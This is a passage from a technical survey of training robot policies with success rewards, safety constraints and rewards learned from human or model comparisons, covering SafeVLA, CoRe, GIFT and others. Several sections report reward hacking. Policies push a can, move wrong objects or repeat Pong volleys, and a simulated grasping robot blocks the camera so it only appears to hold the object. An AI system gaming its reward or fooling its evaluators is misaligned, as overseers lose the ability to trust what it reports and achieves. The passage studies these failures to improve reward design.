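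People's choices can also be inconsistent with any single reward. If someone prefers fold A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits all three choices. Pooling users causes a similar problem. If half of a household wants trousers folded in style 1 and the other half in style 2, each style wins half the comparisons, so both get the same reward. Training then favors neither style, unless the policy's input also identifies whose clothes it is folding.

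## Shortcuts and collisions: what a success reward leaves out

A reward can in principle account for style or caution, but a success reward measures only whether the robot finished the task, so training can change how the robot does the task. Sometimes the change is harmless or even useful, as when a policy learned to push a can instead of picking it up. In another study, a simulated household robot became much better at fetching objects but broke safety rules three times as often as before.

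### A can pushed into place

*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) trained a variant of OpenVLA in simulation with GRPO and a success reward. In one task, a two-armed robot had to move a can next to a pot. The policy first imitated 1,000 demonstrations, in which the robot always grasped the can, carried it and put it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can across the table instead. It found the same shortcut when it had to place one object to the left or right of another. The team calls this "pushcut".

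Success at moving the can rose from 28.1% to 61.2%. On the placement tasks, it rose from 37.5% to 45.3% (left) and from 28.7% to 37.5% (right). The paper doesn't report how often the policy pushed, so it is unclear how much pushing contributed to these gains. Average success over the 12 main tasks in the same simulator rose by 30.5 points, so the gains on the tasks with the shortcut were not unusually large. The policy may also have become better at grasping.

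An invented example shows how a rare behaviour can take over. Suppose the policy grasps the can in 95% of attempts and succeeds in 25% of those, while it pushes the can in the other 5% and succeeds in 60% of those. Its average success rate is about 27%. Pushing does 33 percentage points better than that average and grasping does slightly worse, so training makes pushing more likely. If this is the policy's only choice, the optimal policy under the shared objective with β = 0.25 pushes 18% of the time. Without the KL penalty, it pushes every time. Li and colleagues removed the penalty deliberately, partly because it might have prevented the policy from exploring new behaviour.

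Pushing the can is a useful discovery if the user only wants it beside the pot, but it is a fault if the can is open and full, if dragging it scratches the surface, or if the user asked for a careful grasp. The robot makes the same movements and receives the same reward in each case. Li and colleagues see this as a strength of the success reward, because it leaves the policy free to find solutions nobody anticipated.

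A stricter definition of success could rule out the shortcut by requiring the can to leave the table. The policy could probably still learn, because it already succeeded in some attempts by grasping the can. That starting ability matters, because success stayed at zero on five tasks when the team tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations.

Someone has to foresee or notice the pushing before writing the stricter rule. A person comparing a pushed can with a carried one could prefer the carried one without having thought about pushing beforehand. GRAPE's likelihood term might also rank the push lower for being unfamiliar, but it would penalise an unusually gentle grasp for the same reason.

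Rules meant to make a robot careful can also penalise good attempts. In *CriticHack* (2026), a learned model called Robometer scored images of each rollout and sometimes rewarded the robot for moving the wrong object. One fix is to give no reward whenever the robot moves an object that the instruction doesn't name, but this failed on a drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the neighbouring drawers.

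A more elaborate fix worked better. After each rollout, the software copied the simulator's state, put the unnamed objects back where they started, and scored new images of the scene. In one stacking task, success rose from 19% to 82%, and the trained policies no longer stacked the wrong object. But the fix would be hard to use to train on a physical robot, because it relies on moving objects back in a simulator.

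### Caution as a limit on cost

Instead of changing the definition of success, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, kept a separate account of safety violations. They started with SPOC, a policy trained by imitation in simulated houses, and used reinforcement learning to improve it at finding objects, picking them up, and fetching them from another location. Their objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le b_i\ \text{ for each hazard } i$$

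Here J_r is the average total reward per rollout, J_{c_i} is the average total cost from hazard i, and b_i is the limit on that cost. Each violation adds a cost of 1. The table shows the five hazards and the average cost per rollout for SPOC, FLaRe (SPOC after reinforcement learning for task performance alone), and SafeVLA.

| Hazard | What counts as a violation | SPOC | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
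| Corners | Colliding or getting stuck in a confined space | 7.451 | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spots | Hitting something the robot saw earlier but no longer sees | 5.050 | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile collections | Disturbing fragile objects near the target | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical points | Making an unstable object fall, such as a knife on a table edge | 0.350 | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | Touching a hazardous object, such as a lit stove | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.065 |

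None of these hazards involves a person. Some of the checks also depend on the simulator. To find unstable objects, for example, the program gives every object a small push, detects which ones move, and then restores the scene. A real robot could not safely test a knife on a table edge this way.

To enforce the limit, the team adds the costs together and gives the total a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. PPO then uses a combined advantage for each action:

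$$\hat{A}=\frac{\hat{A}_r-\lambda\hat{A}_c}{1+\lambda}$$

The first term measures how much more reward the action brings than usual, and the second how much more cost. The weight changes during training according to

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\alpha\,(J_C-b)$$

and never falls below zero. If the average total cost J_C is above the limit b, λ rises and safety counts for more. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls and the policy can give more weight to the task.

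On the object-finding task, the cost limit was 2.32, λ started at 0.001, and α was 0.035. SPOC's average cost in testing was 13.5. If the first training batch has the same average cost, λ rises to 0.001 + 0.035 × (13.5 − 2.32) = 0.392. Suppose cutting a corner has a reward advantage of 0.5 because it saves time, and a cost advantage of 2 because it usually leads to two extra collisions. The update lowers its combined advantage from about 0.50 to (0.5 − 0.392 × 2) ÷ 1.392 = −0.20, so PPO starts to discourage it. If the average cost later falls to 1.85, each update lowers λ by about 0.016.

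During training, the cost usually fell below the limit within about the first million of the 15 million steps. The table gives the success rate and average cost for the final policy, SPOC, FLaRe, and a version of FLaRe that subtracts safety costs directly from the reward.

| Method | Find an object | Pick it up | Fetch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, imitation only | 43.0%, 13.5 | 86.0%, 10.3 | 14.0%, 14.0 |
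| FLaRe | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a penalty | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

The fetching results show most clearly that training for task performance can neglect safety. FLaRe raised success from 14.0% to 60.5% but also more than tripled the safety cost. Some of the increase may come from moving around more, since a policy that gives up early has fewer chances to hit anything. SafeVLA succeeded slightly more often than FLaRe, with less than a fifth of the safety cost.

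Across the three tasks, SafeVLA's cost was 83.58% lower than FLaRe's. The paper also reports a 3.85% relative improvement in success, or about 3 percentage points. A gain that small over 543 test tasks could be due to chance, but there is no sign that caution made the robot less successful.

SafeVLA also did better than FLaRe with a penalty added. The penalty barely changed the safety cost of picking things up and made the robot worse at fetching. In a separate test of several fixed weights on the safety cost, none that met the limit had as high a success rate as the adjustable weight. The adjustable weight is useful because a person may find it easier to say how many collisions are acceptable than to decide how much reward to subtract for each one.

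In scenes designed to make every policy fail, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe. SafeVLA tended to explore for a while and then stop, whereas the other policies kept colliding with things. This is evidence that SafeVLA learned to avoid hazards and did not just become safer by completing tasks sooner.

### What the limit still permits

The limit was 20% of the number of violations FLaRe reached at the end of training, so the acceptable level of danger depended on how unsafe another policy was. The same rule would allow 8.7 violations per attempt if it were applied to FLaRe's test results for fetching. Zhang and colleagues chose a percentage to avoid an arbitrary absolute limit, but a household user would probably want a limit based on the harm violations cause.

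The limit also applies to the average cost. A robot that completes nine attempts without a violation and commits 23 in the tenth averages 2.3, just below the limit for finding objects. *ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises such methods for leaving some violations or making the policy too cautious. It trains a model to estimate which situations are still safe, and the robot switches from pursuing the task to recovering when it gets close to danger. In the paper's tests, this reduced safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13.

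Adding the costs together can also hide an important hazard. SafeVLA touched dangerous equipment 0.065 times per rollout, compared with 0.020 for FLaRe. These events are rare, so the increase could be due to chance, but it contradicts the paper's claim of an improvement on all five hazards. Even if the increase is real, it adds only 0.045 to a total cost of 1.77, so it would barely affect training. A separate limit for each hazard, which the original objective allows, would address this, as would a higher cost for more serious harm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that treating every violation as equally serious is a simplification.

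The team also tested whether the policy had learned to avoid hazards in general. GPT-4 reviewed unsafe rollouts and suggested five new types of violation, including hitting walls and knocking objects over. SafeVLA's cost on these was 0.53, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. However, the original rules already covered more than 95% of the new violations, so the test reveals little about different kinds of danger. Evidence from physical robots is also limited, because the team reports that a real robot avoided obstacles while picking things up but gives no success rate or cost.

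### How near is too near

A program can assign a penalty to a hazard if someone has listed it and the robot or simulator can detect it. Contact with a person is a good candidate. *HABIT* (2026), a dataset for training robots to work alongside people, counts a subtask as safe only if the robot doesn't collide with the person or touch anything the person is holding.

A penalty for coming uncomfortably close is harder to write. In *CALM* (2026), 41 participants decided when to stop an approaching robot and rated their comfort. The position of the robot's arm affected comfort most, with ratings 1.11 points lower when the arm was "straight" than when it was "vertical". The room had a smaller effect. When asked what influenced their decision to stop the robot, 39 participants chose distance, 35 speed and 29 the sound of its approach.

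A fixed minimum distance would therefore be wider than necessary in some situations and uncomfortably small in others. A programmer could make the distance depend on the arm, the speed and the room, but would first need to know how much each matters to people. Comparisons or ratings can provide that information. Some of it may vary between users, and the robot then needs an adjustable setting instead of one rule for everyone. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a policy that takes a force limit as an input and was trained with limits between 5 and 15 newtons. A user can change the limit without retraining the policy, although the wrong choice could be dangerous.

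Success rates are a poor guide to comfort. In *R2HandoverSim* (2026), people rated robots that handed them objects. The method with the second-highest success rate in simulation (66.2%) received the lowest average comfort rating, 2.5 out of 5. Another method succeeded less often (59.6%) but was rated 3.2. A robot can also succeed while ignoring a direct request about clearance, as Hong and colleagues found with the policy they trained without style labels.

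No 2026 study appears to have compared people's ratings of a robot's caution or comfort after preference training and after training with a task reward. Related studies tested other things. In *ExpressMM* (2026), people watched a robot with expressive behaviour and gave largely neutral ratings for comfort and safety. *Learning to Assist* (2026) measured people's trust in a collaborative robot, but varied how many actions it carried out before planning again. Planning less often made the robot more efficient, with some minor collisions during handovers. It is therefore unclear whether either training method produces robots that people find more considerate. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same policy, one with each method, and having people rate them without knowing which was which.

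### Dangers missing from the rollouts

A common objection to teaching caution by comparison is that people can judge only what they see. Stored rollouts may lack examples of a rare hazard, just as they may lack examples of a rare side grasp. If a hazard occurs in one rollout in a thousand, there is about a 93% chance that 75 rollouts contain no example, in which case nobody can mark it as worse. A policy that has learned to keep clear of cups might also keep clear of knives, but such generalisation would be an unreliable safeguard.

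This objection is correct, but it applies to rewards too. A policy that practises 10,000 times would encounter the same hazard about ten times, which is useful in a simulator but could mean ten accidents on a physical robot. A success reward might not reflect those accidents. If the robot knocks a knife off the counter and still delivers the mug, it earns full reward. An explicit penalty would account for the fall, but only if someone had thought to include it. A person comparing rollouts could object to a danger nobody had listed, if it appeared on the video and they noticed it.

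Both routes can deliberately include hazards in the training data. SafeVLA used narrow corners, fragile objects and dangerous equipment. Training in one-room scenes without these features raised cost on the object-finding task from 1.85 to 5.01, but it also lowered success from 86.5% to 64.5%, so the simpler scenes were probably worse preparation in general. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) used a dataset of situations in which a robot could injure someone. Its safest model still generated unsafe actions 9.67% of the time, and safety training reduced average success on one set of ordinary tasks from 73.7% to 63.5%.

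Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) did the same for comparisons in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They trained a simulator on recordings of a car-racing game, then let a person drive in it for a few minutes and visit unsafe states on purpose. The person later compared short clips of this driving and could mark a choice as based on safety. In one version of the labels, an ordinary preference has a target probability of 0.75, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.1 under the Bradley–Terry model. A preference based on safety has a target of 1, so training keeps increasing the difference.

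The team reports that these safety reasons can make the car's driving significantly safer but sometimes lower its performance. The study did not involve a VLA or a physical robot, and a learned simulator may misrepresent accidents that are rare in its recordings. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains VLAs in a video model that predicts collisions. This avoids real crashes during practice, but the reward similarly depends on the predictions being accurate.

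For hazards that a program can detect, another option is to check the robot's actions while it works. *VLSA* (2025) argues that a policy trained with safety penalties still has no hard limit on what it can do, and adds a separate layer that enforces explicit constraints. The layer needs no extra training, so it can act on a hazard that never appeared in the rollouts. But someone has to specify the constraint, and the robot's sensors have to detect the danger in time.

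## Learning a reward from comparisons, then practising

A person comparing two rollouts can object to dangerous or clumsy behaviour that no rule covers, but nobody can watch every attempt a robot makes during practice. One solution is to collect a limited number of comparisons, train a reward model to predict them, and use it to score the remaining attempts. The policy then practises with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains it on its own new rollouts using rewards learned from the comparisons.

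DPO starts from the same Bradley–Terry model of choice but trains the policy directly on the compared pairs. With a separate reward model, the policy can also learn from attempts that nobody has compared. This requires more rollouts, and the policy may learn behaviour that the reward model scores too highly.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues set the pattern with three processes that run side by side.

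1. The policy practises in a simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to increase the predicted reward.
2. Software picks pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls the two equal, or says that they can't be compared.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model gives every step a reward, and these add up to a total for each clip. The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two clips' totals into the probability that a person prefers the first. Training makes people's choices as probable as possible. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make occasional mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. To find useful questions, the team trained three reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions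 differed most.

A simulated robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons. The researchers made the comparisons themselves in less than an hour, at about four seconds each. Meanwhile, the robot collected about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The clips in the 900 pairs total at most an hour, so the researchers saw little more than 1% of the robot's practice.

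The developers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. Part of it multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that rose with the robot's height. The robot learned to flip, but OpenAI called its flip "a lot less elegant". This suggests that comparisons were a quick way to specify a backflip. The result is weak evidence that no written reward could match them, because two hours is a short time to tune a reward and the developers judged the elegance themselves.

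A more systematic test used eight simulated robotics tasks in which the robot couldn't see the real reward. Policies trained on 700 human comparisons per task performed almost as well as policies trained on the real reward. Policies trained on 1,400 comparisons that software made using the hidden reward performed slightly better than those trained on the real reward. The team suggests that the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually comes shortly before a real reward, which made learning easier.

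The study also supports comparing clips rather than scoring them. The researchers found consistent comparisons much easier to give than consistent scores. Even with perfectly accurate scores, a reward model fitted to each clip's total reward worked much worse on the robotics tasks than one fitted to comparisons, probably because the totals varied so widely. Scores can still break ties between successful rollouts, but a team that uses them has to apply the scale consistently.

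Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, which can cause problems when the policy practises. Adding 0.1 to the reward of every step adds 2.5 to each of two 25-step clips, so the predicted choice stays the same. During practice, however, the same 0.1 gives a 200-step rollout 10 points more than a 100-step one, so the policy may learn to take longer than necessary. Christiano and colleagues normalized the learned rewards to average zero. They also made all rollouts the same length, because the time at which a rollout ended could reveal information about the task.

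### Changing what a diffusion policy already does

Hopper began with random movements, but a pretrained policy can already do its task, and the user may only want it to avoid an area or align the blocks it stacks. In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) adapted diffusion policies to such preferences. They ran the policy, sampled random images from its rollouts, and had a person choose the better image in each pair. They trained a reward model on these choices, then used it to train the policy further with reinforcement learning.

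Much like Flow-SDE, the method uses the probability of each random denoising step in place of the missing action probabilities. The reinforcement learning algorithm treats each of these steps as an action and gives them all the reward that follows the finished movement.

The learned reward covers only the new preference, so a policy trained only to maximise it could forget the original task. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues penalise the policy for moving away from its pretrained version. They can't compute the KL divergence for the finished movement, so they use an upper bound, the sum of the divergences at each denoising step. They tested the method on pushing a block in two dimensions and on a simulated stacking task. They report that the policies adopted the new preferences without compromising performance on the original task, and that the penalty kept them from over-fitting to the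 learned reward.

Comparing single images limits what a user can express. An image shows whether two blocks line up, but not how fast the arm was moving or whether it had just bumped into something. Christiano and colleagues also found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results with single images as with clips.

*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) also learns a reward from images, but it uses the comparisons to adjust a pretrained vision network so that the network represents what matters to the user. It then computes the reward by matching image features with optimal transport, which measures the least total change needed to turn one set of features into another. This is meant to require much less feedback than learning the visual features and the reward together.

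In the paper's example, a robot often picked up a bag of crisps by squeezing the middle, which could crush the contents. After training, it held the bag by its edges, as the user preferred. Both grasps lift the bag, so a reward for lifting alone would be the same for both.

### CoRe: a written reward and a learned one

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) learns only part of its reward from comparisons between videos. A language model writes the rest as code.

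GPT-4.1 mini writes the code, proposing four reward functions in each of five searches. The usual way to choose a function is to train a policy with each one and see which policy completes the task most often. For hammering in a nail, this method favoured rewards that put most weight on the nail's position, and the robot could learn to strike the nail with the hammer's handle. During training, CoRe instead chooses the function that agrees with the largest share of the stored comparisons, so it doesn't need to train a new policy for every proposal.

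The other module learns from the outputs of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which receives a task description, images of the start and the goal, and a few frames from each of two clips. Gemini labels which clip is better and gives every frame a progress score from 0 to 1. An image-based reward model learns to predict these labels. A second term in its loss keeps the rewards within a clip roughly in proportion to the progress scores, so if three frames score 0.3, 0.6 and 1, the last should earn the most. The software limits each module's reward to between −0.5 and 0.5, and the policy maximises the sum of the two rewards.

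Ni and colleagues tested CoRe on seven rigid-object tasks from MetaWorld and three tasks with cloth, rope and water. The table gives the MetaWorld success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | Button press | Hammer | Peg insertion | Average of 7 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 66.7 | 60.7 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| Code, before selection by comparisons | 17.3 | 34.4 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
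| Code, after four rounds of selection | 59.3 | 54.0 | 88.0 | 83.4 |
| Learned, without progress scores | 3.3 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 42.3 |
| Learned, with progress scores | 8.7 | 49.3 | 36.0 | 59.0 |
| Code and learned (CoRe) | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Benchmark's own shaped reward | 100.0 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 |

Both modules contribute. Selecting code by comparisons raised its average by 30 points, and adding the learned reward raised it by another 16. Using a stronger model did not make up for leaving out one of the modules. On the hammer task, the code-only result rose to only 54.7% with GPT-5.4, and the learned-only result rose to 62.6% with Gemini 3 Flash.

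On the cloth, rope and water tasks, the learned reward alone did better than the code alone, probably because soft objects are harder to describe in a few lines of code. CoRe did better than the benchmark's own reward on rope but worse on cloth and water. Its main advantage is therefore that nobody has to write a detailed reward. One training run needed at most 500 comparisons and cost about $0.37 in model fees.

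For the real-robot tests, the team recreated five tasks in simulation, trained the policies there, and ran them on a UR5 arm without further training. In 20 trials per task, CoRe's policies opened the drawer 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the best other method on each task, turned the dial 70% of the time (compared with 45%), and hammered in the nail 80% of the time (compared with 35%). CoRe also folded the cloth with an average error of 3.2 cm and pulled the rope to 84% of its full length. The robot used markers and colours to locate the objects.

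Gemini, rather than a human, supplied the preferences. The team prompted it to prefer the clip that ends closer to the goal image, and made the robot arm transparent in the simulated images so that Gemini would focus on the objects. Gemini therefore could not have marked down a clip for jerky or threatening arm movements. In a check against actual task progress, it chose the right clip in 51.5% of cases and the wrong one in 15.0%, and gave no preference in the rest. About 23% of the preferences it gave were wrong, similar to the error rate in PLARE.

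CoRe is good evidence that comparisons can repair an incomplete written reward, even when many of them are labelled wrongly. Its comparisons are about progress, so they don't test whether a robot can learn how a particular user wants a task done. Its policies were also small networks trained from scratch on object positions, not pretrained VLAs.

### Human comparisons with reasons

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) used human judgement to train a simulated vehicle to reach a goal in a two-dimensional off-road scene without hitting obstacles. People compared 350 pairs of paths with the same start, goal and obstacles, and gave reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

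The reward model had to predict both the choice and the reasons from features such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. During practice, the policy received the task reward plus the learned reward, weighted by 0.1 or 0.2. The vehicle reached the goal without a collision in 67.5% of attempts with the task reward alone and in 77.5% with the learned reward added at a weight of 0.2. Its average path was also about 1% shorter with the added reward. If each success rate covers 120 attempts, which would fit the percentages, the 10-point gap could be due to chance.

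A separate comparison varied how the reward model was trained. Some versions used a smoothing term, which penalises large rewards and sudden changes between steps. Three annotators chose between matched paths without knowing which policy had produced them. The table shows the results with the learned reward weighted at 0.2.

| Training of the reward model | Obstacle clearance | Success | Chosen by annotators |
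|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 1.78 | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 2.01 | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons and smoothing | 2.05 | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Comparisons, reasons and smoothing | 2.18 | 73.3% | 80.0% |

With a reward learned from comparisons alone, the vehicle succeeded no more often than with the task reward, and annotators usually preferred the path it took with the task reward. A choice between two whole paths reveals little about which moments were good or bad, so many different step-by-step rewards fit the same 350 answers. Reasons and smoothing both narrow down the possible rewards. Smoothing worked at least as well as reasons on both measures and required no extra answers from people.

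The safety result is harder to interpret because the tables include no clearance figure for the policy trained on the task reward alone. That reward already penalised the vehicle for coming close to obstacles. The comparisons may only have strengthened this penalty, which a programmer could have done by changing one number, and Nayak and colleagues did not test a heavier penalty. Their annotators also judged drawn paths in a flat simulation, and those judgments are weak evidence of how cautious a robot would seem to someone standing beside it.

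### Carrying an intention to new objects

A learned reward can be useful for objects outside its training data only if it captures what the user was trying to achieve. Suppose a user shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The reward model might learn to avoid laptops in general, although the user only wants to keep liquids away from electronics. More examples like this one would not distinguish between the two goals.

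*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses this without retraining the reward. It first gives GPT-4o pairs of behaviours from the same scenes. Each pair contains the user's demonstration and a standard controller's behaviour, such as taking the shortest path. GPT-4o describes the intention that would explain the difference, for example "pack art supplies".

When the robot later meets a new object, GPT-4o decides whether the object matters to that intention. If it does, the software treats it as the corresponding object from training. Otherwise, it counts as a distraction. If f is this substitution and R the original reward, the reward for a new rollout ζ′ is

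$$\tilde R(\zeta')=R\big(f(\zeta')\big)$$

A robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush can therefore give the same reward for packing modelling clay. A method that matches objects by appearance might choose a dish scrubber instead, and one that matches them by name might choose a toothbrush. The match also depends on the user's intention, so if the user were setting aside painting supplies, an easel would match but the clay would not.

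The team tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects, measuring how often the reward picked the trajectory the user would prefer. A known reward stood in for the user. GIFT did about 20% better than the next-best method on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and 7% better on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. Asking GPT-4o to match objects without first stating an intention worked less well. On a real Franka arm, GIFT's reward favoured packing the clay and storing a phone with the valuables.

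GIFT supports only part of the case for learning from comparisons. Contrasting wanted with unwanted behaviour helps GPT-4o infer the intention, but the reward comes from demonstrations. The robot used that reward to choose between planned movements, not to practise. Substituting one object for another is also crude, since handling clay exactly like a paintbrush could squash it. The team warns that the inferred intention may be too broad or too narrow, and GIFT doesn't yet ask the user when it is unsure.

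A user who can describe the behaviour they want may not need to compare anything. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn written instructions into two rewards. One scores the choice of the next subtask, given the previous one, and the other scores how the robot carries it out. They prove that this pair can express more than a single reward based on the current state and action. In their experiments, agents with both rewards completed their tasks and followed the instructions more closely than agents with a single reward. Comparisons remain useful for qualities that people recognise but can't describe.

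### When the policy exploits the reward model

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour like that in its comparisons, and practice can lead the policy to behave differently. Suppose a robot carries a plate gently in 50% of its rollouts, carries it roughly in 49.9%, and drags it along the counter in 0.1%. The reward model has learned to give 1.0 for gentle carrying and 0.2 for rough carrying. None of its comparisons included dragging, and it mistakenly gives dragging 1.5. The table shows the optimal policy under the shared objective for different values of β, the weight of the KL penalty.

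| β | Gentle | Rough | Dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.9% | 30.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 94.7% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% |
| 0.05 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 97.8% |

Weakening the penalty at first makes the robot gentler, because the policy optimizes for the part of the learned reward that is correct. Past a certain point, the policy mostly optimizes for the reward's errors. The predicted reward rises throughout, so someone has to look at the rollouts to decide when to stop weakening the penalty.

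Comparing new rollouts during practice is a better remedy than relying on the penalty alone, because a person who sees the dragged plate could correct its score. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same volley repeated endlessly. DPO can also make an unseen behaviour more likely, as with the route over the obstacle, but it has no practice stage in which a person might notice it.

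New comparisons don't help if the person judging them is fooled as well. One of OpenAI's simulated robots, trained to grasp objects, put its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The developers solved this by adding lines to the image that made depth easier to judge. On a physical robot, a second camera or a touch sensor could serve the same purpose.

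The robot time needed for rollouts depends heavily on the starting policy. The backflip's 70 hours of experience would be a long time on a physical robot, even without resets. CoRe trained for 500,000 steps on each MetaWorld task, which would take about 28 hours at five commands a second. Both started without a working policy. With VLAC's learned progress score, a pretrained VLA reached about 90% success within 200 attempts. Learning a reward from comparisons should be practical on a real robot under similar conditions, although VLAC's score was learned from the order of video frames rather than from preferences.

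For a single correction to a policy that already works, training directly on a few dozen pairs is simpler and gives the policy less opportunity to exploit an error. A reward model becomes more attractive when the wanted behaviour is rare in the stored rollouts, or when several policies need to learn the same preference. FDPP and CoRe both learn rewards from images, so their comparisons don't depend on a particular robot's motor commands. A team could reuse such a model on a different arm, as long as people check the new robot's rollouts for behaviour the model has never scored.
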